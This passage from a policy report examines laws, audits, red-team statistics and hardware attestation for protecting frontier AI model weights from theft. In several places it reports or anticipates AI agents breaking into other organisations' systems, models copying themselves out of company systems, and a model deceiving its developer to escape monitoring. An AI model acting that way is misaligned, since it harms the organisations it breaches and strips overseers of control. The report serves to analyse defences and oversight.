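The case against involving the public in security decisions is that most people lack the facts and that publishing them may help attackers. A voter cannot tell whether a site needs SL3 or SL4 without knowing who is likely to attack it. But a detailed public answer would show attackers where the defences are weakest.

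Outsiders often notice what a company misses or prefers not to mention. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that public pressure can work faster than legislation, because companies fear that their own staff will come to see them as the villains. This pressure is uneven, since nuisances such as noisy turbines attract more attention than security flaws such as careless passwords.

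Keeping flaws secret also protects less than it used to. The Mondaq roundup cites researchers who found that, on average, attackers now exploit flaws before anyone discloses them. Publishing an unrepaired flaw still helps slower attackers, so companies should keep the details private until they have a fix.

Public involvement also gives decisions legitimacy, because people who bear a risk have a claim to help decide whether it is worth taking, even if they cannot design the defences. Voters and their representatives should decide how much danger to accept and who pays to reduce it, and leave the choice of locks and software to specialists. They can make these decisions using a general account of the risks and costs, which would help an attacker very little.

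### What citizens are owed in return

Notice should reach people in time for them to act. A user needs to know promptly if a thief has read their conversations, and a neighbour needs to know before there is a fire how officials would announce an evacuation.

If officials refuse to release information or to enforce a law, they should give their reasons in writing. "National security" is too broad to count as a reason by itself. In the summer of 2026 the government used it both to restrict Anthropic's models and to defend xAI's turbines. When the full reasons are secret, a judge should read them in private and decide whether they justify the refusal.

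Citizens also need a way to complain and get an answer. California's monthly updates to employees are a good model, and governments could extend them to contractors and outside researchers. The person handling a complaint should not report to the manager the complaint is about.

Several bills would give the public more say over who pays for data centres' energy and infrastructure. The No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill that would direct the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from the costs of supplying data centres.

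Legislators could apply the same principle to security. The operator would pay for the training and equipment that the local police need for its site, and taxpayers would pay for air defence, which protects everyone nearby. A council can settle the operator's share most easily before it grants a building permit, while the operator still needs the council's consent.

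## Legal duties of AI companies to keep their systems secure

A council can attach conditions to one building, but a company may keep copies of a model's weights in several buildings and more than one country. Duties to protect the weights therefore have to come from wider laws. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that deal with the security of leading AI companies:

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
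|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as in California | The same as in California |
| Security duty | "Adequate" protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | Much the same as in California | The same as in California, plus a yearly outside audit |
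| Who sees the evidence | The Commission's AI Office gets a detailed report, and the public gets a summary at most | The public gets the plan | The public gets the plan | The public gets the plan and a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting | Five days for stolen weights, under the Code | 15 days, but for stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours for a "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, but for stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured |
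| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with plans and audits from January 2028 |

All four laws cover companies mainly according to how many calculations go into training a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed the American threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

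The threshold will also miss some models it ought to catch. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, in two years a newcomer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing power. The American laws would not apply to the newcomer's model, though it would still be just above the European threshold.

### The European duty of "adequate" protection

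Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble lists the dangers, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests protecting algorithms, servers and data sets as well as model weights.

The EU AI Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity is too vague for an engineer to implement on its own. The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code may use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined that summer, have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

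Under the Code, a company first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outside criminals as capable as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, which closely follows RAND's description of its OC3 attackers. They must also include insiders, including senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The minimum is therefore close to SL3, a little above where Thiergart placed most leading companies in May 2025.

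The Code does not name foreign states. It adds only "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the model can do. The developer of a leading model could hardly claim that it did not expect interest from a foreign intelligence agency. But the company writes its own security goal, so it could promise to stop a routine state operation without promising anything about a top-priority one.

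The company then has to choose measures that meet the goal. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from an association of security professionals, lists four that the Code requires against insiders:

- Background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain that access.
- Training in how to recognise and report insider threats.
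- Isolated environments around models, to make it harder for them to copy themselves out.
- Checks of the training data for signs of tampering.

The Code also calls for regular security reviews by outsiders. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it has to justify the change.

That justification goes into a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to describe the Security Goal, the measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The company may black out passages only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. The company has to publish a summary for the public only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out anything that would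 weaken its defences.

The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing something worse than what is free. Open-weight models are perhaps four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so many closed models would lose the Code's protection within a year. But a hospital that relies on an older model still needs to know that nobody has tampered with it. It is also unclear how to compare two models when one is better at programming but worse at biology.

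If someone steals a model's weights, or the model copies them out by itself, the company has five days to tell the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

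### The Commission's new powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for tests, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. But the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and intends to use the new powers where those discussions fall short.

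By 1 September, the EU had sent formal requests for information to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Such requests come before any formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients.

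The Commission said only that the first group concerned the safety and security of models, which could mean stolen weights, escaping agents or both. The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, so agents were presumably the more urgent worry.

It is doubtful whether the AI Office can judge the answers. It had 140 staff before the new powers began, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Forty people can read ten companies' reports but would struggle to test the companies' defences, especially as they also have to assess the risks of biological weapons and other misuse. Virkkunen has said that the newest models are increasingly difficult to evaluate, according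 to dpa and TVN24.

### Published plans and audits in three American states

California's SB 53 was the first of the three American state laws. According to Crowell & Moring, all three apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, so a company can't avoid them by having its offices elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. OpenAI supports this outcome, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support is understandable, since one set of similar laws is cheaper to follow than fifty different ones, and these laws require very little.

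The newest and strictest of the three is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315. From January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. Another is how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, but the law sets no minimum standard for either subject.

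Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares this approach to American securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. The approach is flawed because a hospital cannot opt out of being harmed by a stolen model the way an investor who dislikes a company's disclosures can refuse to buy its shares.

Akerman adds that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a company follows its own plan. Illinois requires yearly independent audits to check this, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out as the main difference from the other two laws. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may read everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the company can require the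 auditor to read these documents on its premises and take no notes.

The auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied" with the law and how good its internal controls are, but not whether its security would stop a particular attacker. The auditor needs experience of working with experts in the safety of advanced models, but the law does not mention expertise in computer security. The company publishes the report with redactions, and state officials who ask for it also get a redacted version, so they might never see the auditor's description of a serious weakness.

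California has dealt with auditing separately, in SB 813 and AB 1405. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and follow rules on their independence. These rules do not add a duty to protect model weights.

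The weakest part of the Illinois law is its definition of a critical safety incident. It includes the theft of weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", and California's definition has the same condition. In the invented case of the former engineer's account, the European Code would have required the company to report the theft within five days. Under the Illinois law, the 72-hour reporting period would begin only when the company had good reason to believe that the attack on the hospital had killed or hurt someone, which would be too late to warn hospitals.

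The same gap could affect real incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face appears to fit the Code's category of serious breaches, which covers cyberattacks involving a company's model. It would probably have fallen outside the Illinois definition because nobody was hurt. That definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even without an injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not arise in a test designed to provoke it.

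A $3 million fine is also too small to change a large company's decisions. In the earlier example, a firm that raised its yearly security spending from $69 million to the $427 million that is best for society would end up about $286 million a year worse off. The fine would not justify that increase, even if the firm were certain to pay it otherwise. By contrast, the European maximum for a firm with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. A 20 per cent chance of paying that each year would justify the extra spending, if the spending removed the risk of a fine.

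Illinois can fine a large developer for a materially false or misleading statement about how it carries out its plan, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But only the attorney general can bring such a case, and first has to find out that the statement was false.

### Why American federal law is thinner

Congress has not passed a law that requires AI companies to protect model weights, but some general rules apply. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it important to investors. That rule does not cover companies without listed shares, and a theft that mostly endangers people other than investors may not matter much to investors.

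The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, the president and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. A company that ignored it might suffer in its dealings with the government, but that would depend on what the White House wanted at the time, and the public would have no say.

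The most developed proposal for a binding law is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A federal audit requirement would apply in every state, and Illinois would accept compliance with it in place of its own law if the federal requirements were roughly as strict or stricter.

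How the federal and state laws should fit together is still in dispute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters article, reports that in September three senators were drafting a separate bill that would override state AI laws. The bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block a model's release, a decision that could be challenged in court. Democrats have since won both houses. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

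Crowell & Moring describes two other proposals, both about containment. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards for the secure use of AI agents. An off switch would help against an escaping agent as long as it was still running on the company's own machines, but would not help against a stolen copy.

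### Testing a model is different from guarding it

The American AI Security Act, despite its name, is mainly about what models can do. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, so that the agency could look for abilities that might help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Executive Order 14409 already offers a similar review that is voluntary.

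A developer could pass this review even if its weights file were unguarded. The review also comes too late for security, because it takes place at the end of development and a thief can copy the weights at any point after training begins. For this reason, the Code's security commitment covers the whole life of a model, until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

Reviews of what a model can do are still useful for securing it, because they show how much protection it needs. If the NSA found that a model could break into hospital networks without human help, the law could require its developer to meet a higher security level immediately. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no such requirement. Adding one would probably improve security more than the review alone.

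The AI Cyber Defense Act, which another pair of congressmen introduced in October, deals more directly with theft, but only one kind. MeriTalk reports that NIST would work with companies to define distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by asking it large numbers of questions, and to write standards for detecting and preventing them. The standards would be voluntary. NIST would have to publish them within a year of finishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing.

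### Security conditions on exported chips

The federal government has much more control over companies that want American chips abroad, because it can refuse the sale. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme that lets an approved foreign data centre receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operator must describe its physical and digital security and accept inspections by American officials. In January 2026, when the department relaxed its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China, it similarly required buyers to show that they had sufficient security procedures.

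These conditions are mostly meant to keep the wrong people from getting or using the chips. Smugglers can take chips to another country, and customers can rent their computing power remotely. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the department issued an interim rule to deal with Chinese developers that rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has also begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers may attach to the annual defence bill, would legally require location checks for exported chips.

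A data centre that has guards, controlled access and regular inspections to satisfy an export licence is also harder to steal model weights from, though knowing where a chip is does not show whether a thief can copy the model running on it. Because of these licences, a data centre in the Gulf may have to answer questions from American officials about its security that nobody has the power to ask of one in Virginia.

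### Britain and China

Britain has focused on the buildings and services that AI companies rent. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended existing security duties to larger data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' computer systems. It required an initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and set fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The bill had no category for AI developers. In the case of the poisoned update, it would have imposed duties on the rented data centre but might have imposed none on the company that let the program near its weights.

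China's duties apply to nearly anyone who runs a computer network, including AI companies. Operators must grade their systems on a five-level scale and protect each one according to its grade. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other operators have had four. An operator reporting within an hour will often not yet know what was taken, but an early, incomplete warning is more useful to other possible victims than a thorough report that comes too late to prevent harm. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the highest fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. China's rules specific to generative AI mostly cover the content that models produce and the data they learn from.

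### Measures, outcomes and plans

A law can require an AI company to adopt specific security measures, to keep out specific kinds of attackers, or only to publish its security policy. A company could comply with any of these rules and still have its model weights stolen.

The Code's background checks are a rule about measures. Take the earlier example of a spy trying to recruit one of the 200 people who can each copy the weights alone. If background checks halve the chance of recruiting any one of them, the spy's yearly chance of success falls from about 63 per cent to about 39 per cent, and the company has done everything this rule asks. A company that skipped the checks but cut the list to 20 people would have broken the rule and brought its risk down to about 10 per cent. (These figures are invented too.)

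Article 55 sets an outcome, "adequate" protection. A company could plan only for criminals and dishonest employees, build defences that stop both, and convince the AI Office that its goal is reasonable, but a foreign intelligence agency could still get in through a supplier's update. Outcomes are also hard to judge afterwards. A regulator learns little by counting thefts, because a careless company may go years without one while a careful company suffers one in its first year.

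The Illinois law requires a security plan. A company could promise to keep its weights on password-protected servers and to review the passwords once a year. If it did so, it could pass this part of its audit even though one capable professional might defeat its security in a few weeks. Since Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible. Publicity gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare their plans. But a company may redact details to protect its security, and those are often the details that would show how weak the plan is.

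### The case for flexible rules

The best argument against detailed rules is that they go out of date. For years, many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. In 2017 NIST advised against the practice, because people tended to respond by choosing weaker passwords. If a statute had required regular changes, companies would have had to continue the harmful practice until the legislature repealed the law. AI hardware changes much faster than passwords do. Confidential computing, which RAND's experts thought was not ready for everyday use in 2024, might be routine by the time a law about it took effect.

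A company that uses its best model only for its own research can cut the model off from the internet, but a company that sells access to millions of people cannot. A single list of required security measures would be either too weak for the first company or impossible for the second to follow. A detailed public list would also help attackers by showing them which defenses to expect at every site.

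The Code lists measures and lets a company replace one if it can explain why the alternative works as well. This compromise seems partly right, since the explaining falls to the company, which knows its own systems best. But someone has to be able to judge the explanation. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a company ran its background checks, while deciding whether an unusual design would stop ten professional hackers for several months takes specialists, access to the system and probably weeks of work.

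A government with few specialists would therefore do better to require a short list of ordinary measures, such as physical security keys and the prompt closure of old accounts. These are cheap, easy to check and unlikely to become harmful. For stronger attackers, a law could specify the class of attack that a model with given abilities must withstand and let the company choose the methods. The Code comes closest to this by describing an attack by ten professionals with €1 million, but none of the four laws sets such a standard for attacks by states.

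## Forms of evidence and what each can prove

A law that names a class of attack is useful only if someone can tell whether a company's defences would stop such attacks. Counting thefts isn't enough to tell, so outsiders have to judge from other evidence, which ranges from the company's own statements to a signed report from a chip.

### Statements and certificates

A company's own statement takes little effort to write, and often nobody checks it. In May 2025 OpenAI described how it would protect its models in partnerships with other countries. It promised "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards", and close oversight of everyone with access. A company at SL2 could honestly write much of this, because the statement doesn't specify how strong an attacker the defences should stop.

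A statement is more useful as evidence when it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company's controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lists those attackers, including organised criminals and corporate espionage teams, and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* could therefore use the policy's own wording to argue that the company was falling short. But such an argument is hard to settle without inspecting the defences.

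A security certificate requires an outside examiner. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks whether a company's stated controls exist and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over several months. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security risks, a certification body checks whether the company follows the standard.

Examiners check samples, so they are more likely to find repeated failures than isolated ones. Suppose 1,000 people have left a company and an examiner checks 25 of their accounts at random. If the company forgot to close one account in ten, the examiner has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it forgot only the former engineer's account, the chance of finding it is 2.5 per cent.

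Neither certificate requires anyone to test a company's security by trying to steal the weights, and the company chooses which systems the certificate covers. A company could hold both without limiting the data that leaves the machines storing its weights. IAPS found no security standard specifically for AI data centres, though the SL5 draft came later.

Some certificates may also be worthless. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower has accused Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork, of fabricating evidence for both kinds. Delve allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved the evidence without proper checks. The company denies this and says that independent auditors are responsible for the reports and that it supplied only standard templates. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies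 may be relying on reports that don't describe real controls.

### Bug bounties

A company runs a bug bounty by publishing a list of systems outsiders may attack and a price for each kind of flaw, then paying once it has confirmed a report. A good programme runs all year and attracts many people with different methods.

The size of an unclaimed reward affects what an outsider can infer from it. If a company offered $1 million to anyone who could prove they had reached its weights, and nobody claimed it for a year, that would be some evidence that the weights are hard to reach. An unclaimed reward of $5,000 would show very little, since a skilled researcher could earn more elsewhere and a thief could sell the flaw for far more.

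Most participants in a bug bounty attack from the internet. They can't bribe an engineer or walk into the data centre, so a bounty shows little about those routes. A company can also make its record look better by leaving its weakest systems out of the bounty. And a bounty for one problem shows little about another. The bounty Anthropic described when it launched Claude Opus 4 focused on getting past the filters that stop the model from helping to make weapons, which has little to do with stealing the model.

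### What failed attacks prove

In a red-team exercise, the company and the testers agree on a goal, such as reaching the weights, and on which systems and methods are allowed. The testers then attack and report how far they got. A successful attack proves that a way in exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none.

Let p be the chance that one attack succeeds. If ten attacks are independent of each other, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

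(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failed attacks are therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent. A criminal group with that chance at each attempt would be almost certain to get in within twenty attempts. Lowering the bound takes many more exercises than any company is likely to run:

| Independent exercises, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
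|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even these figures are too favourable to the defence, because real exercises are not independent. A company often hires the same firm again, and the firm's staff try familiar techniques on the same systems. If ten exercises amount to only three independent ones, the bound rises from 26 to 63 per cent. The company also changes its systems between exercises, so an early result may apply to machines it no longer uses.

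The testers may also be weaker than the attacker in question. A team of three hired for three weeks falls far short of the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 class. Testers must obey the law, so they can't blackmail an employee or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part. The 26 per cent is a bound on the testers' chance of success, and a stronger attacker's chance could be higher. Giving the testers a head start, such as an employee's login, makes up for some of the difference.

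Choosing which results to publish is the easiest way to cheat. A company whose defences fail 26 per cent of the time would get about fifteen clean reports from twenty exercises, and could publish only ten of those. It could not select results this way if it had to register every exercise with an auditor before the attack began.

### Audits with access to secrets

An auditor can examine parts of a company that testers never reach. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check AI companies' safety and security claims using information the public can't see. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have some interest in the demand for audits. But they are frank about what each of their four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) would miss:

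| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to one system and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and interviews across the company | Sloppiness and basic security failures | Problems in areas outside the sample, and deliberate concealment |
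| AAL-3 | Years, with access to any system, decision or person | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, and hardware that someone altered before delivery |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

AAL-2 is the lowest level that gives much assurance about the security of weights, because an auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The firm in the earlier example, which spent $69 million a year on security, could afford any of them.

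Finding qualified auditors is harder. Brundage and colleagues think only a few hundred people work full-time for the specialised organisations that test advanced AI. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year and the top two levels no earlier than 2027.

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give a false impression of the company. They may examine a well-defended public service but not the poorly defended storage for the model weights. Or they may study the company's best-known model and never hear of a customised copy in a customer's data centre. A company could deliberately mislead an auditor by improving security in the areas it expected the auditor to visit. Auditors should therefore choose their own samples and give the company little notice.

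Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. For example, if an auditor approved a data centre with one connection to the outside, the approval would end when the company installed a second.

### Tests by state agencies

The quarterly attacks by US agencies that Nevo proposes would be much closer to attacks by RAND's top two classes of attacker, because the agencies could use methods that are illegal for private firms. If an agency got in, the company would learn of a weakness that ordinary testers might never have found.

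Tests by an intelligence agency have the same statistical limit. If four attacks in a year all fail, the upper bound on the chance of a successful attack is still 53 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent would take nearly fifteen years of failed quarterly attacks. An agency may also hold back its best methods, because using a secret flaw in a test risks exposing it. Having to reveal every flaw to the company afterwards would give it another reason to hold back.

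The public would probably learn only that the company had passed. A government that wanted a company to succeed could announce a pass after an easy test, so an inspector general should be able to read the full record.

### Proof from the chip

Remote attestation lets a company check from a distance which software a machine is running. It works together with confidential computing, so that even the machine's owner can't read the data in its memory. A typical check has five steps:

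1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that only that chip holds.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The AI company's computer checks the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the company approved.
5. If both match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

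*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current equipment. An Intel processor encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud provider's software never holds. The links between the processor and the Nvidia AI chips, and between the AI chips themselves, are also encrypted. An AI developer that rents the machines gets one signed report from the processor and another from the AI chip. It must check both, but then it no longer has to rely on the provider's word for what the machines are running.

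But attestation shows only which software is running. The poisoned update's fingerprint would have matched, because the AI company itself had approved the update. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might leak data by combining several individually permitted operations, and that current AI chips can't prevent this. Attestation also can't rule out another copy of the weights on a machine that never reports.

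Physical access is the most serious known weakness. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000, largely from second-hand equipment, and used it to extract a signing key from a fully trusted Intel machine. Earlier work had put the cost of such a device at about $170,000. With the key, they could forge attestations and run AI software without any protection while still passing Nvidia's check. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacker must also take control of the machine's operating system, but that the attack takes only three minutes.

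Both Intel and AMD processors were affected, and neither company promises to stop such attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can fix the underlying problem in its current processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the technology fast, so customers still have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines.

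One remedy is to accept attestations only from machines in known, secure buildings. The proof then depends partly on guards and locks, which an auditor has to check by ordinary inspection. Attestation remains strong evidence that a remote criminal hasn't tampered with a machine, but weak evidence that a corrupt technician, or an agency that can get one hired, hasn't done so. For the most sensitive uses, *AI Security Priorities* calls for research into stronger hardware designed to protect model weights.

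### A worked security case

A security case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. Suppose a company uses its best model only for internal research and claims that no outside criminal group can copy the weights unnoticed. This claim needs a time limit for detection, because an alarm cannot stop the theft once all the weights have been copied. A better claim is that the company would notice such a theft in time to cut the connection.

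| Step | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every copy of the weights is in one isolated part of the data centre. | An auditor searches the company's storage, including its backups. | A researcher has kept a copy elsewhere. |
| 2. All data leaving that part passes through a device that limits the flow to 100 kilobytes a second. | An auditor traces the cables and tries to send data faster. | There is another way out. |
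| 3. The file is one terabyte. | An auditor measures it. | The thief compresses it. |
| 4. The company notices a theft and cuts the connection within 14 days. | Testers try to steal a dummy file. | The criminals are better at hiding than the testers. |

Anyone can check the arithmetic that connects these steps. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes. At 10 megabytes a second, the thief would have the whole file in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, long before the 14 days were up. At 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, which is about eight times as long as the company needs.

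The margin has to be large enough to cover any mistakes in the assumptions. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows with a simple model of theft that compressed weights are easier to steal. If the thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, the theft would take 29 days, and the claim would still hold. It would also hold if the thief instead found three more exits with the same limit. If both happened, the theft would take about a week and the claim would fail. A single exit with no limit, perhaps on the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, could also make the claim fail.

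The word "outside" is also a problem, since a criminal group can bribe an employee. A limit on the network does not slow someone who carries a disk out of the building. The company should show, with evidence, that nobody acting alone can copy the weights to a disk, or say openly that its claim excludes bribed staff. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes a way to catch weights leaving through a model's answers, openly states that its method does not cover uploads from a developer's laptop or theft of the machine itself.

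The case doesn't depend on keeping the group out of the network, which is its main advantage over a record of failed attacks. Suppose that ten attempts to get in all failed, and that the company caught all twenty trial thefts of the dummy file in time. The chance of a break-in could still be 26 per cent, and the chance of missing a theft 14 per cent. If the two defences fail independently, the chance that a group gets past both is about 4 per cent. (The results are invented, and a group skilled enough to get in may also be good at avoiding alarms.)

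A public service would need a different case, because millions of users need far more than 100 kilobytes a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests keeping the limit low by having the best model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user. Ordinary text also compresses much better than weights, so the company can shrink legitimate answers more than a thief can shrink the weights.

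Anthropic has said it limits outgoing data in this way, and called its first limits "preliminary". The announcement gives neither the limit nor the file's size, so an outsider can't do the division.

### Who should see what

A company could share the evidence for this case without showing all of it to everyone:

| Audience | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Which attackers the claim covers, who checked it and when, how much access the checkers had, and the result | Network plans and details of unrepaired flaws |
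| Customers | Also which services and data centres the claim covers, and prompt notice when that changes | Details of systems they don't use |
| Auditors | The full case, the records behind it and interviews with staff | Secret intelligence about attackers |
| Cleared officials | The auditors' full report, the results of any state tests and relevant intelligence | Customers' private data |

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, get the full report, while the public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Without that statement, the company alone would decide how to describe its weaknesses. Under the Illinois law, state officials may see only a redacted report. At least one official with a security clearance should be able to read all of it, because otherwise the state can't tell whether the company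 removed passages to protect its defences or its reputation.

Auditors who know a company's defences become targets. They can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and dividing the work so that no one auditor knows everything. Confidential computing may also help by letting an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the tests. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems outside normal service.

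### Whether disclosure helps attackers

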